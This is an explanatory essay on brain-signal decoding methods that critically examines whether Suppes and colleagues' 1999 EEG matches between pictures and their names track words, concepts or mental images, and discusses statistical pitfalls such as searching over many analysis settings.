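# Word, concept or image: what a decoder of brain signals tracks

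## What does a brain-signal decoder do, and what might its label refer to?

Brain decoding methods use a recording of someone's brain activity to infer what the person was seeing, hearing or doing at the time. A computer program, called the decoder or classifier, receives many recordings with their labels ("circle", "square") and fits a rule that connects the two. Researchers then give it new recordings without labels and count how often it predicts the right label. Carlson, Grootswagers and Robinson (2019), in *An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG*, trace the methods back to Vidal, who asked in 1973 whether electrical brain signals could control a prosthetic limb or a spaceship. To control a device, a decoder only has to be accurate. Neuroscientists, who adopted the methods about 25 years later, want to learn how the brain represents things, which accuracy alone doesn't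 show.

In one kind of experiment, volunteers look at drawings of a circle, a square and other simple things while electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity, and a decoder learns from the recordings to tell the drawings apart. The researchers then test it on recordings from people who read the printed names instead. Someone reads "circle", and the decoder outputs "circle", even though the printed word looks nothing like the drawing. Suppes, Han and colleagues reported matches of this kind in 1999, in *Invariance of brain-wave representations of simple visual images and their names*.

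Seeing the shape and reading its name must produce some common feature in the signal, but the label doesn't show what that feature reflects. Perhaps the viewers silently named the drawing, so both groups had the word in mind. Perhaps both groups were thinking about what a circle is. Or the readers may have pictured something round.

### What the recordings pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference point such as the earlobe. The voltages come mainly from pyramidal neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These cells lie roughly parallel, so their tiny currents add up, but a great many must be active together to produce a detectable signal at the scalp. A typical response involves millions of synapses (contacts between neurons), according to *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna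 and colleagues, 2026). EEG follows changes from one millisecond to the next, but the skull and scalp blur the voltages, so researchers can locate the source only to within centimetres.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. It is as fast as EEG and locates sources better, because bone hardly disturbs magnetic fields. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, rate its spatial resolution as finer than a centimetre but note that it largely misses deep structures and currents that point straight out of the head.

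Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses up oxygen, and the body responds by sending more oxygenated blood than the tissue needs. The scanner detects this change because blood with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties, and it maps the signal in cubes called voxels, a few millimetres across. The signal is delayed, because the blood response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity begins according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*, and 6 to 8 seconds according to Zhang and colleagues.

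A person can see a drawing of a circle, recognise it, silently name it and start to imagine another one well before the blood response peaks, so fMRI blends these steps together. EEG and MEG can show the order of the steps, but a decoder that uses every sensor at once mixes activity from visual and language areas. All three instruments record the combined activity of very large numbers of cells, and researchers infer a word or an image from it afterwards.

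### Training and testing

Carlson and colleagues explain the procedure with an imaginary EEG experiment. A participant sees an "X" 40 times and an "O" 40 times, wearing a cap with 64 sensors. To keep things simple, take only two sensors at the back of the head and only the moment 100 milliseconds after the letter appears. Each trial then comes down to two voltages, x₁ and x₂, and the 80 trials make 80 points on a flat graph. A linear decoder, the kind most neuroscientists prefer, computes

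s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers "X" when s is above zero and "O" when it is below. Training means choosing the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b so that the line s = 0 separates the X points from the O points as well as possible. With all 64 sensors the sum has 64 weighted terms instead of two, and nothing else changes.

With enough weights, a rule can fit the random noise in the trials it was built from, so the researchers test it on trials it wasn't built from. They divide the 80 trials into four blocks of 20, train on three blocks, test on the fourth, and repeat until each block has been used once as the test. The decoder's accuracy is the average over the four tests. The researchers can then repeat the analysis at other moments after the stimulus and plot accuracy over time.

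A decoder's accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Chance is 50% with two equally frequent labels and 10% with ten. A score slightly above chance may still be luck. With two equally frequent labels, someone who guesses by tossing a coin on 80 trials will get 44 or more right (at least 55%) about one time in five. To check for this, researchers often shuffle the labels thousands of times, repeat the analysis each time, and count how often the shuffled labels produce a score as high as the real one.

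Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, applied this procedure to real MEG recordings. Twenty volunteers saw pictures of 48 objects, half of them animate (a parrot, a dog) and half inanimate (a chair, a banana), for 66 milliseconds each. The decoder classified each picture as animate or inanimate. Its accuracy was 50% until the picture appeared, rose clearly above that about 80 milliseconds later, and stayed above it for almost all of the 600 milliseconds analysed. They also made a deliberate error by testing the decoder on its own training trials. That version scored above chance before any picture appeared, which is impossible unless the method is flawed.

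Grootswagers and colleagues also compared two ways of splitting the trials into training and test sets. Each picture appeared many times, so an ordinary random split puts some "car" trials in the training set and others in the test set. The decoder could then label the test trials correctly from the look of that particular car, without using anything that inanimate objects have in common. To prevent this, they held out every trial of one object, trained the decoder on the others, and tested it on the held-out object. The two splits gave different results early in the response, when the brain is processing simple visual features, and more similar results later. This suggests that for a short while "animate" was partly a label for the looks of individual pictures.

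The label was "animate" because the experimenters had sorted the pictures that way. They could have sorted the same 48 pictures by size and trained a second decoder on the same recordings. *Testing for interactions in multivariate data* defines what a decoder predicts as an experimental variable, meaning a distinction that the researchers built into the experiment. If they had replaced the label "animate" with "category 1", every accuracy figure would be the same. The English word on the label is therefore no evidence that the brain activity is related to an English word or to the idea it expresses.

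### From one kind of stimulus to another

Cross-decoding follows the same procedure, except that the training trials and the test trials use different kinds of stimulus. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, illustrate it with apples and bananas. A decoder learns to tell the two fruits apart from the brain activity of people who look at them, and the researchers then test it on activity from people who touch them. If it still identifies the fruit more often than chance, researchers usually conclude that the brain activity has something in common across sight and touch. The circle case has the same form, with pictures and printed words in place of sight and touch.

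This is a more demanding test than decoding each kind of stimulus separately. Imagine that a drawn circle raises the voltage at sensor 1 and a drawn square lowers it, while the printed words "circle" and "square" have those effects at sensor 2 and don't affect sensor 1. Separate decoders for drawings and words will both work well, but the one trained on drawings relies on sensor 1, so it will perform at chance on words. Kaplan and colleagues describe a similar result from an fMRI experiment by Dinstein and colleagues, in which people either made or watched the hand movements of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, a decoder could identify both the movements people made and those they watched, but a decoder trained on one kind could not identify the other. The region may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one active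 when making movements and the other when watching them.

A decoder for circles and squares relies on the difference between circle trials and square trials. When it transfers from drawings to words, the difference that separates the two drawings also separates, at least in part, the two words. Any difference shared by the drawings and the words can produce this result. Kaplan and colleagues point out that if one of two objects draws more attention than the other, both when people see it and when they hear it, a decoder could succeed across the two senses by tracking only attention. Using many objects that differ in many ways makes this explanation less likely. It doesn't show whether the decoder tracks a word, a concept or an image, because these are richer than attention and differ from object to object just as the stimuli do.

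The direction of the test can matter too. In one experiment that Kaplan and colleagues review, a decoder trained on imagined hand actions worked on performed ones, but a decoder trained on performed actions failed on imagined ones. Nobody has a settled explanation for such asymmetries. Kaplan and colleagues recommend that researchers report both directions to avoid selecting the better result.

### Word, concept and image

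A *lexical representation* is an internal state that represents a word as a word, with its sound, spelling or grammar. A *concept* is what a person knows or thinks about a kind of thing, however it came to mind, for example that dogs are animals, that they bark and that people keep them. A *perceptual image* is an internal state that represents how something looks or sounds, whether the person is perceiving it or only imagining it. The three usually occur together in everyday thinking, so it helps to look at pairs of stimuli that separate them.

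| Pair of stimuli | Word | Concept | Perceptual image of the thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" and "couch" | different | the same, or nearly | similar, if the reader pictures anything |
| English "dog" and Portuguese "cachorro" | different | the same, or nearly | similar, if the reader pictures anything |
| "bat" the animal and "bat" for hitting a ball | same sound and spelling | different | different, if the reader pictures anything |
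| photographs of a poodle and a wolfhound | the same, if the viewer thinks "dog" | the same, at the level of dog | different |

A decoder that tracks the sound or spelling of words should treat the two bats alike and distinguish "sofa" from "couch". One that tracks concepts should do the reverse. With the photographs, a decoder that depends on the exact look of the poodle should fail on the wolfhound, but success would not rule out that it relies on visual features most dogs share.

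Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Someone who keeps poodles may think "poodle" instead of "dog", and then both the word and the concept differ between the photographs. Anyone who reads the word "circle" has a perceptual image of its six letters, but the image that could explain a match with the drawing is that of a round shape. Inner speech, such as silently hearing the word "circle", is in a sense an auditory image, but it belongs with the lexical representation here because its content is the word.

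The circle is a particularly bad example because most of what people know about circles is how they look, so the concept and the image are hard to distinguish even in principle. A dog would be a better example, since much of what people know about dogs has nothing to do with how they look.

Experiments give some support to both of the non-verbal candidates. Stokes and colleagues (reviewed by Kaplan and colleagues) trained a decoder on fMRI recordings of people looking at the letters "X" and "O". Using activity in a visual region that responds to objects, the decoder correctly labelled recordings of people who only imagined the letters. Imagining a shape can therefore produce activity similar enough to that produced by seeing it for a decoder to work on both. Buchweitz and colleagues trained a decoder on bilingual people reading the names of objects in Portuguese and tested it on the same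 people reading the English names. Decoding also worked from English to Portuguese. The sound or spelling of the words would not readily explain these results, but a shared concept would, and so would picturing the object when reading its name in either language.

### Three questions about one label

When a decoder correctly outputs "circle", three questions are easy to confuse: which stimulus the person got, what information the signal carries, and what the brain uses that information for. The experimenters already knew the stimulus from their log before they trained the decoder. The second question is statistical, and above-chance accuracy on held-out trials partly answers it by showing that the signal differs between circle trials and the others. The third question is about causes inside the head, and the accuracy score doesn't answer it.

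Suppose that people's eyes move differently when they look at a circle than when they look at a square. The eye movements leave electrical traces in the recording, and a decoder can use these to label the trials correctly. The signal then carries information about the shape, but the brain need not use those traces to recognise shapes. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that information a decoder can extract need not be information the brain uses. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A decoder's success is evidence that a state meets the first of these two conditions.

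The "referent problem" is the question of which internal item a decoder's label refers to: a word, a concept, a perceptual image or something else. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term in neuroscience or philosophy. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed that the brain uses the decoded information, since brains presumably use words, concepts and images alike. It is hard to settle with the circle experiment because every circle trial involves something that is called "circle", is known to be a circle and looks round. If each stimulus has one name, one meaning and one look, a decoder that tracks any of the three will give the same answers on every trial, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which one it tracks. Suppes and colleagues favored the word, mostly for reasons other than their accuracy figures.

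## What did the 1999 experiments on pictures and their names find?

The philosopher Patrick Suppes and his colleagues ran two EEG experiments in 1999, with 14 volunteers in all. In the first, they used brain waves evoked by ten drawings to identify the drawings' names, and got six right when the names were printed and six when they were spoken. In the second, which used eight colours and shapes, they got five or six right. They concluded that the brain represents a seen circle by the word "circle", and took this as support for an eighteenth-century theory of general ideas.

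### From many trials to one wave

Most of the voltage in a single EEG trial is unrelated to the stimulus. When researchers average a volunteer's responses to many showings of the same drawing, the part that recurs on every trial remains and the rest tends to cancel out. To classify waves from one kind of stimulus, Suppes and colleagues averaged half of the trials for each item into a model wave, called a prototype, and the other half into a test wave. They also averaged across people.

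They then filtered the waves. A filter of 3 to 20 Hz keeps the parts of a wave that rise and fall between 3 and 20 times a second and removes slower drifts and faster jitter. To classify a filtered test wave x, they compared it with the prototype pⱼ of every item j by computing

Dⱼ = Σ (x(t) − pⱼ(t))²

where the sum runs over all recorded moments t from a start time s to an end time e. The item with the smallest D is the answer. Suppose there are only three moments and the test wave has the values 2, 5 and 1. If the circle prototype is 1, 4, 1 and the square prototype is 4, 1, 3, then D is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the circle and 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 for the square, so the method answers "circle".

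Each comparison used the signal from one sensor, or the voltage difference between one pair of sensors. For cross-decoding, Suppes and colleagues made the prototypes from responses to pictures and the test waves from responses to names. Averaging the responses left only one test wave per item, so the scores are out of ten or eight.

### Ten drawings and their names

Ten people took part in the first experiment. The items were circle, square, line, arrow, dog, man, fish, cube, face and star. Each was presented ten times in each of four forms: a stick drawing, the printed word, the word spoken by a woman and the word spoken by a man.

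For seven of the volunteers, the researchers had measured every sensor against a reference point behind the ear, and they averaged the recordings from these seven. When the prototypes and test waves both came from drawings, they classified all ten items correctly. With spoken words, they classified seven of ten correctly for the female voice and nine for the male voice. With printed words, they classified only five correctly. Guessing would get one of ten right on average.

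They then used the drawing prototypes to classify the names, and got six of ten correct for both the printed words and the words in the female voice. They give no figure for the male voice. The waves for the drawn circle and the printed word "circle" look very similar when plotted together, with peaks at nearly the same times for the first 700 milliseconds. For the drawn square and the spoken "square", they moved the speech wave 50 milliseconds earlier in the plot because the response to speech was slightly slower.

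Someone guessing at random would get at least six of ten right about once in 6,800 attempts. That figure applies to a single test with every detail fixed in advance, but Suppes and colleagues did not fix the details beforehand.

### Eight colours and shapes

The second experiment used four colours (blue, green, red, yellow), which filled the screen, and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, line). Eleven people took part, one of them twice, and Suppes and colleagues counted that person's two sessions as two subjects. This time the volunteers had a task, which was to press a key to show whether two stimuli, presented one after the other, were the same. In a separate part of the session, all the stimuli were spoken words, and the volunteers judged whether the two voices in each pair were the same.

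The most demanding comparison divided the twelve subjects into two groups of six. The prototypes came from the brain waves of one group as they looked at pictures, and the test waves came from the other group as they read or heard the names. Then the groups swapped roles. The table gives the number of names identified correctly, with the sensor pair, filter and time window that produced each score. The sensor labels refer to standard positions on the scalp. F is towards the front, P towards the back, C across the middle and T at the sides, with odd numbers on the left and even numbers on the right.

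| Names to identify | Pictures from group 1, names from group 2 | Pictures from group 2, names from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| printed | 6 of 8 (F3–F7, 9–20 Hz, 330–825 ms) | 5 of 8 (Cz–C4, 10–22 Hz, 440–700 ms) |
| spoken, same-or-different word task | 6 of 8 (C4–T4, 6–14 Hz, 290–875 ms) | 5 of 8 (C3–T3, 7–19 Hz, 270–700 ms) |
| spoken, voice task, female voice | 6 of 8 (C3–T3, 10–23 Hz, 90–500 ms) | 5 of 8 (P4–T6, 6–12 Hz, 330–800 ms) |
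| spoken, voice task, male voice | 5 of 8 (C4–T6, 4–10 Hz, 370–975 ms) | 5 of 8 (C4–T6, 6–10 Hz, 260–950 ms) |

The scores were five of eight (63%) and six of eight (75%), and averaging everyone together gave the same two scores. Suppes and colleagues call these results generally better than those of the first experiment, since 63% is more than 60%, but guessing is easier with eight items than with ten. Random guessing gets at least five of eight right about eight times as often as it gets at least six of ten right.

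Scores out of eight are also coarse. With the data averaged across all subjects, the picture prototypes identified six of the eight printed names, while prototypes made from the printed names identified five. The difference is a single wave, which is weak evidence for the surprising conclusion that pictures are a better guide to printed words than the printed words are.

In the comparison of pictures with spoken names in the table's second row, where six of eight were right, the method took the word "square" for the colour yellow and the word "red" for a triangle. Suppes and colleagues infer that similarities between brain waves don't follow ordinary categories such as colour and shape. Two errors are too few to support this. Each item has seven possible wrong answers, four of them in the other category, so two random errors would both fall in the other category about a third of the time.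 They mention one more error, from a comparison of pictures with pictures, but their article is inconsistent about it. According to the text, the method took the square for yellow, but the list of results marks green as the misclassified item, and confusing green with yellow would be an error within a category.

Suppes and colleagues were also surprised that D was smaller between pictures and spoken words than between two sets of pictures or two sets of spoken words. But D is a sum of squared voltages, so it depends on how much of the signal the filter lets through and on the length of the time window. The three comparisons used different sensor pairs, filters and windows, which makes their values of D hard to compare.

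### Why Suppes and colleagues chose the word

Suppes and colleagues claim that the brain waves for a picture and its name are similar. They also make the stronger claim that, within a few hundred milliseconds of someone seeing a circle, the cortex represents it by the brain wave of the word "circle".

Suppes and colleagues connect their findings to an old dispute about abstract ideas. John Locke thought that the mind can form a general idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene. George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea, since any triangle he imagined had some particular shape. David Hume agreed with Berkeley and argued that a general idea is just a particular idea attached to a word. The word lets the idea stand for similar things and brings them to mind when needed. The researchers see the brain waves they recorded as evidence for Berkeley and Hume.

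I would expect the same match if Locke were right.

A drawing of a circle and the word "circle" could produce similar brain waves because both evoke Locke's general idea. The dispute is about how one idea can cover triangles of different shapes, but the volunteers saw only one drawing of each shape. In Hume's theory, a word goes together with a particular image, so reading "circle" should bring a round shape to mind, and the match could come from that shape as easily as from the word.

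Suppes and colleagues address the possible objection that the cortex may be representing the visual image and not the word. Their main reply is that the signal they use for recognition is one-dimensional. It varies in time and has no spatial layout, like a spoken word and unlike a picture.

This reply doesn't work because a single EEG sensor records only one voltage at each moment, whatever the brain is doing. Even if the cortex held a detailed two-dimensional image of a circle, the sensor would record a single line going up and down. The signal is one-dimensional because of the instrument, so its shape isn't evidence for the word over the image.

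They also reply that the waves for spoken colour and shape words closely resemble those they had found for many other words. This is evidence that spoken words produce similar kinds of waves, but it doesn't show what the waves from pictures represent. If a picture's wave resembles a word's wave, one could equally say that the brain represents the word by the picture.

Suppes and colleagues draw their last argument from memory research. People who read words and recall them straight away tend to confuse words that sound alike. Purely visual memory usually fades in less than 200 milliseconds, while short-term memory for sounds lasts 2 to 5 seconds, so storing a simple picture by the sound of its name would be efficient. This is a reasonable argument that people often name what they see. But the researchers also cite work on a longer-lasting form of visual short-term memory, which only some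 researchers attribute to words. And even if naming pictures is efficient, it may not have produced the waves in these experiments.

### Three hundred words before the first picture

In the first experiment, every volunteer heard 200 words, then read 100 printed words, then saw 100 drawings. By the time the first drawing appeared, they had heard or read its name 30 times in the same session, so it would have been natural to silently think "fish" when they saw the drawing of a fish.

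Silent naming can probably produce a usable signal. In *Brain wave recognition of words*, Suppes, Lu and Han (1997) asked five volunteers to look at printed words and silently "say" each one. With seven words, the researchers classified between 34% and 91% of the test waves correctly; guessing would give 14%. But some of that accuracy may have come from the look of the printed words.

The word trials came first, which supports the word explanation in one way. The volunteers hadn't yet seen the drawings, so they couldn't have been remembering them during those trials, although they could still have pictured a circle or a fish of their own. But if the match came from volunteers silently naming the drawings, the earlier word trials may have caused them to do so. We would then learn what people do after 300 words, but much less about how the brain normally represents a shape.

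For the second experiment, Suppes and colleagues number the picture condition first but don't explicitly say in what order the conditions ran. Seven of the eleven people had also taken part a few months earlier in the first experiment, whose words included "circle", "square" and "line".

### Choosing the best of many settings

In both experiments, Suppes and colleagues looked for the sensor, filter and time window that gave the highest recognition rate, and reported that rate. For the first experiment they left out the time windows, because changing the window often made too little difference to pick the best one.

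*Invariance between subjects of brain wave representations of language* (Suppes, Han and colleagues, 1999), a companion paper on sentences, describes the procedure. The researchers filter and classify the waves with each setting on a list, then select the best result. The prototypes and test waves come from separate trials, which is good practice. But the researchers choose the settings by their scores on the test waves, so the test is no longer independent of the choice.

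*Brain-wave recognition of sentences* (Suppes, Han and Lu, 1998) describes a search through roughly 28,000 combinations of settings for each sensor. The search covered three lower limits for the filter, three filter widths, and start and end times in steps of about 15 milliseconds, after some earlier exploration to find the right region.

The 1999 article on pictures and names doesn't give the number of settings, so take an invented one. Suppose the researchers tried each of the 15 sensor pairs in the second experiment with 5,000 combinations of filter and time window, or 75,000 settings in total. Suppose also that the waves from pictures and names have nothing in common, so that each name has a 1 in 8 chance of a correct answer. The probability of five or more correct out of eight is then

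P(X ≥ 5) = Σₖ₌₅⁸ C(8, k) (1/8)ᵏ (7/8)⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00123.

This probability is small for one setting, but 75,000 settings would produce about 92 scores of five or more by chance, including about six of six or more. A researcher who reports only the best setting would very likely report a score of 63% or 75%.

Real settings are not independent. A filter of 3 to 10 Hz and one of 3 to 10.5 Hz let through almost the same wave, so they succeed and fail together. The expected number of lucky scores is still 92, but they come in clusters, so a search is more likely to find none. If the 75,000 settings were equivalent to only 500 independent attempts, about 46% of searches through meaningless data would find a setting that reaches five of eight, and about 4% would find one that reaches six of eight. Nobody can tell from the published scores which figure is closer to the truth.

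Researchers could check this by running the usual label-shuffling test on the original recordings, as long as they repeat the entire search after every shuffle and keep the best score each time. An even simpler check, using the two groups in the second experiment, would be to take the best setting from one direction and use it unchanged in the other. Suppes and colleagues don't report this second check, and the best settings in the table differ between the two directions in every row. Some difference would be normal even with a real match, because people's brains and heads vary.

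In the companion paper, Suppes and colleagues plotted the recognition rate for different filters and found that it declined smoothly away from the best score. They took this as decisive evidence against random fluctuation, and in 1998 they had given similar smoothness as a reason for not reporting standard significance levels. But neighbouring filters let through nearly the same wave, so one would expect good scores around the best one even if it was lucky.

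None of this makes their strongest results doubtful. In the companion paper, they correctly identified 43 of 48 printed sentences using prototypes and test waves from different people. No search of this size would produce that result by luck. The problem is with scores such as five of eight, which the claim about pictures and names depends on.

### How the group's statistics and claims changed

In 1997, Suppes and colleagues had already corrected for part of the search by computing the probability that the best of n sensors would get k or more answers right by chance, which is 1 − P(X < k)ⁿ if the sensors are independent. All but one of their 24 results were significant at the 1% level. The correction accounted for the choice of sensor but not for the search for the best filter.

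Suppes and Han (2000), in *Brain-wave representation of words by superposition of a few sine waves*, reanalysed the recordings of the eight colours and shapes. They pooled the responses to pictures, printed names and spoken names into one wave per item, and found that the sum of five sine waves reproduced each pooled wave well enough to classify all eight correctly. However, they had built the sine-wave versions from the same data that they then classified, so the perfect score shows that a few frequencies can summarise a wave but is weak evidence that a new recording would match it. Because the best time windows were longer than people need to process a word, they also conjectured that the waves might mix the sound of a word with associated, broadly semantic information.

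By 2009 the group had changed its statistics considerably. In *Partial Orders of Similarity Differences Invariant Between EEG-Recorded Brain and Perceptual Representations*, Suppes, Perreau-Guimaraes and Wong (2009) acknowledge that the older method may overestimate accuracy because the settings are chosen using the same data on which the method is tested. Their correction compares the best score with the best score expected by chance over the whole search. In an experiment on the consonants p, b, t and g, the search covered 83,160 settings, close to the invented number above. They identified 41 of 64 test waves on average, a result that remained highly significant after the correction.

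The scores for pictures and names would not pass a correction that treated all 75,000 settings as independent. Under that assumption, even a score of seven out of eight would occur by chance in about 22% of searches, and only eight out of eight would be convincing. The correction is too strict, but it shows how little eight test waves can establish after a large search.

Suppes and colleagues also used cross-validation, choosing their settings using only the training trials. With 19 words taken from printed sentences about European geography, they classified 15% to 19% of single trials correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that the recordings carry information about which word someone is reading. The experiment used no pictures, so it doesn't fix the problem with the 1999 comparison. They still concluded that certain brain waves "are representations of these words".

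*Models and Simulations in Brain Experiments*, a later book chapter by Suppes, reports an experiment in which eleven people either saw a red stop sign or heard the word "Go". A classifier told the two apart more than 95% of the time. The volunteers then imagined one of the two, and the best version of the analysis was right between 60% and 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sign and the spoken word differ in physical form, wording and meaning, so the classifier could have relied on any of these.

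In *A Revised Agenda for Philosophy of Mind (and Brain)*, Suppes follows Hume in describing thought as a network of associations. Its nodes are brain representations of words, and can also be visual or auditory images. When someone hears "Rome is the capital of France", activity spreads to the node for Paris, even though Paris wasn't mentioned. In such a network, a drawn circle could activate the word and the word could activate an image, so a match between the two waves would not show which node was responsible.

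Crangle, Perreau-Guimaraes and Suppes (2013), in *Structural Similarities between Brain and Linguistic Data Provide Evidence of Semantic Relations*, trained a classifier on brain responses to spoken sentences about geography and looked at which words it confused. They compared these confusions with two models of word meaning: WordNet, a database in which experts arranged words by meaning, and a statistical model that counts words as similar when they appear in similar texts. The confusions fitted WordNet better. But the sentences followed a few fixed patterns, with "north" and the other directions always in the middle, so some of the confusions may reflect a word's place in the sentence.

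Crangle and colleagues also list the transfer between words and pictures among the group's earlier results. They conclude that the brain waves represent "something that could be called the meaning of the words". In 1999, Suppes and his co-authors took the same kind of transfer as evidence that the brain waves represented the name.

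## What else could make the two signals match?

The 1999 scores for pictures and their names are weak evidence, but other researchers have since found transfer between pictures and words with better statistics. Kaplan and colleagues review an fMRI experiment in which Shinkareva and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings of people reading the names of tools and dwellings. The decoder could then tell whether people were looking at a picture of a tool or a dwelling. Training on pictures and testing on words also worked, as did testing on a person whose recordings were not used in training.

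Even a solid match like this has at least seven possible explanations. It could come from a shared concept, silent naming, imagery, or one representation triggering another by association. The decoder may also be relying on a coarse attribute such as size, on something the volunteers were doing for the experiment, or on a flaw in the design.

### Three explanations with the same score

Imagine a brain with only three channels, one each for the image, the name and the concept. Each channel reads 1 for a circle, −1 for a square, and 0 when it adds nothing to the signal. The table lists only the circle, because the readings for a square are the same with the signs reversed.

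If the match comes from a shared concept, the drawing activates the image and the concept, and the word activates the name and the concept. If it comes from covert naming, the drawing activates the image and the name, because the viewer silently thinks "circle". If it comes from imagery, the word activates the name and the image, because the reader pictures something round.

| Explanation | Drawing (image, name, concept) | Word (image, name, concept) | Weights from the drawings | Score of the word "circle" |
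|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared concept | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| covert naming | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| imagery | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |

The decoder's weights are the difference between the two drawings, circle minus square. For the shared concept that is (1, 0, 1) − (−1, 0, −1) = (2, 0, 2), so the word "circle" gets a score of

2×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 2.

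The word "square" gets −2. With the dividing line at zero, the decoder labels both words correctly. Covert naming and imagery produce the same two scores through other channels. (A 0 in the concept channel doesn't mean that the person has forgotten what a circle is, only that this knowledge leaves no trace in the signal.)

Training on words and testing on drawings again gives a score of 2 in all three cases. The score is always twice the sum of the channel-by-channel products of the two patterns, so swapping the training and test sets doesn't change it. Testing in both directions therefore can't distinguish covert naming from imagery, even though naming leads from the picture to the word and imagery leads from the word to the picture.

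In this imaginary brain, a researcher could simply look at which channel carries the match. But real electrodes record mixtures. Suppose that two electrodes read 2 and 1 for the drawing of a circle, and 1 and 2 for the word. Each explanation can produce exactly these readings:

| Explanation | Electrode 1 records | Electrode 2 records |
|---|---|---|
| shared concept | image + concept | name + concept |
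| covert naming | image + name | 2 × name − image |
| imagery | 2 × image − name | image + name |

The minus signs are realistic because a current pointing the other way produces a voltage of the opposite sign. Anatomy makes some mixtures more plausible than others, but EEG often can't locate currents precisely enough to show which mixture an electrode records.

### What a match rules out

Successful transfer proves that one weighting of the channels separates the items in the same direction for pictures and for words. The match therefore can't come only from features found in one modality, such as the curve of a drawn line or the shapes of printed letters. It also can't come from anything that is the same for every item, such as how awake the volunteers were.

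A picture and a word can produce matching signals even if different neurons respond to each. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, showed how this can happen, using the primary visual cortex, where researchers already know a lot about what the neurons do. Five people looked at striped patterns in an fMRI scanner. A decoder learned to tell two positions apart with the stripes at one angle, and then did so very accurately with the stripes at other angles. Most neurons in this area are sensitive to both position and angle, so a change of angle activates largely different neurons. But each voxel contains neurons for every angle, and fMRI adds up their activity, which hides the change. Researchers would usually conclude from the decoder's success, wrongly in this case, that the area represents position independently of angle.

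Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend also comparing the decoder's numerical outputs in the two conditions. In the position experiment, these outputs differed in 17 of 20 analyses, even though accuracy hadn't dropped. When transfer succeeds but the outputs differ, they call the result inconclusive. They also simulated a brain with completely separate codes and still got successful transfer, but they had tuned the simulated measurements to produce it. The simulation therefore shows that a false match is possible but doesn't show that it is common. This concern also applies to EEG, because an electrode adds up the activity of even more neurons than a voxel does.

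### Concepts, silent names and mental pictures

According to the shared-concept explanation, someone who recognises a drawing of a dog and someone who understands the word "dog" both think of an animal that barks, and this thought produces a similar signal. Shinkareva's results with tools and dwellings fit this explanation well. An experiment by Correia and colleagues does too. They played spoken words to people fluent in Dutch and English, and a decoder trained on the words in one language identified their translations in the other, most clearly in the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the side of the brain.

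Behavioural evidence supports covert naming. Meyer and colleagues showed people a picture of a boy, followed by four pictures that included a buoy. People tended to look at the buoy, although it has nothing in common with the boy except a name that sounds the same in some accents. Von Holzen and Mani (2014), in *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages*, describe this experiment and extend it to German speakers who knew English. Their volunteers saw pictures in silence and then heard German words, while doing a picture-matching task that didn't require language. Brain responses to the German words depended on whether they sounded like the picture's German name, and also on whether they sounded like its English name.

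Adults who search for an object among pictures also tend to look at things whose names sound similar, and Chabal, Hayakawa and Marian (2021), in *How a picture becomes a word*, found a weaker effect in children as young as eight. But people don't name everything they see. In *Different Loci of Semantic Interference in Picture Naming vs. Word-Picture Matching Tasks*, people took 708 milliseconds on average to find the one picture out of four that matched a word, and 667 to name a single picture, so they can hardly have named all four before they answered.

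The imagery explanation requires the opposite process, in which a word leads to something like seeing. Kaplan and colleagues review several experiments in which decoders trained on brain activity from seeing also worked on activity from imagining. Reddy and colleagues trained a decoder while people looked at tools, food, faces and buildings, and it could then identify which of these categories people were imagining. This worked with activity from visual areas that respond to whole objects, but not from areas that process simpler features. Albers and colleagues used striped patterns instead of objects and found that decoding also transferred in the areas that process simpler features.

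In most of this research, volunteers imagined things because someone asked them to. For imagery to explain a match between pictures and words, readers would have to picture the thing unprompted, and on enough trials to affect the signal. Horikawa and colleagues came closer to this situation when they successfully decoded the images that people experience as they fall asleep. But drowsy people have little else to look at, and a volunteer who reads a hundred words in a row may not bother to imagine each one.

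### Associations and coarse attributes

Covert naming and imagery are both forms of co-activation, in which one representation activates another because the two have often occurred together. The association can also run weakly in both directions. Suppose a drawing activates the name at half strength and a word activates the image at half strength. The patterns are then (1, ½, 0) and (½, 1, 0), the weights are (2, 1, 0), and the word's score is again 2×½ + 1×1 = 2. The match here comes from a link between an image and a name, without a common code. If the link were broken, the match would disappear, although the person could still recognise the picture and read the word.

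A decoder could succeed by tracking something other than the word, concept or image. If a drawing of a dog and the word "dog" both make a volunteer think of a leash, the decoder could correctly answer "dog" by detecting the thought of a leash.

A coarse attribute is a property that divides the items into a few large groups. Dwellings are bigger than tools, for example, so the decoder for tools and dwellings might have tracked only size. Size is part of what people know about houses and hammers, but a decoder that tracks only size would also classify a mountain as a dwelling. Emotional tone could also make the two signals match. *Fear in the mind's eye* reports that a classifier trained on signals from one brain region, the right anterior insula, could distinguish cues that people had learned to fear from safe ones. It worked when trained on imagined cues and tested on seen ones, and the other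 way round. Such a classifier could track the threat without any information about what the cue looks like.

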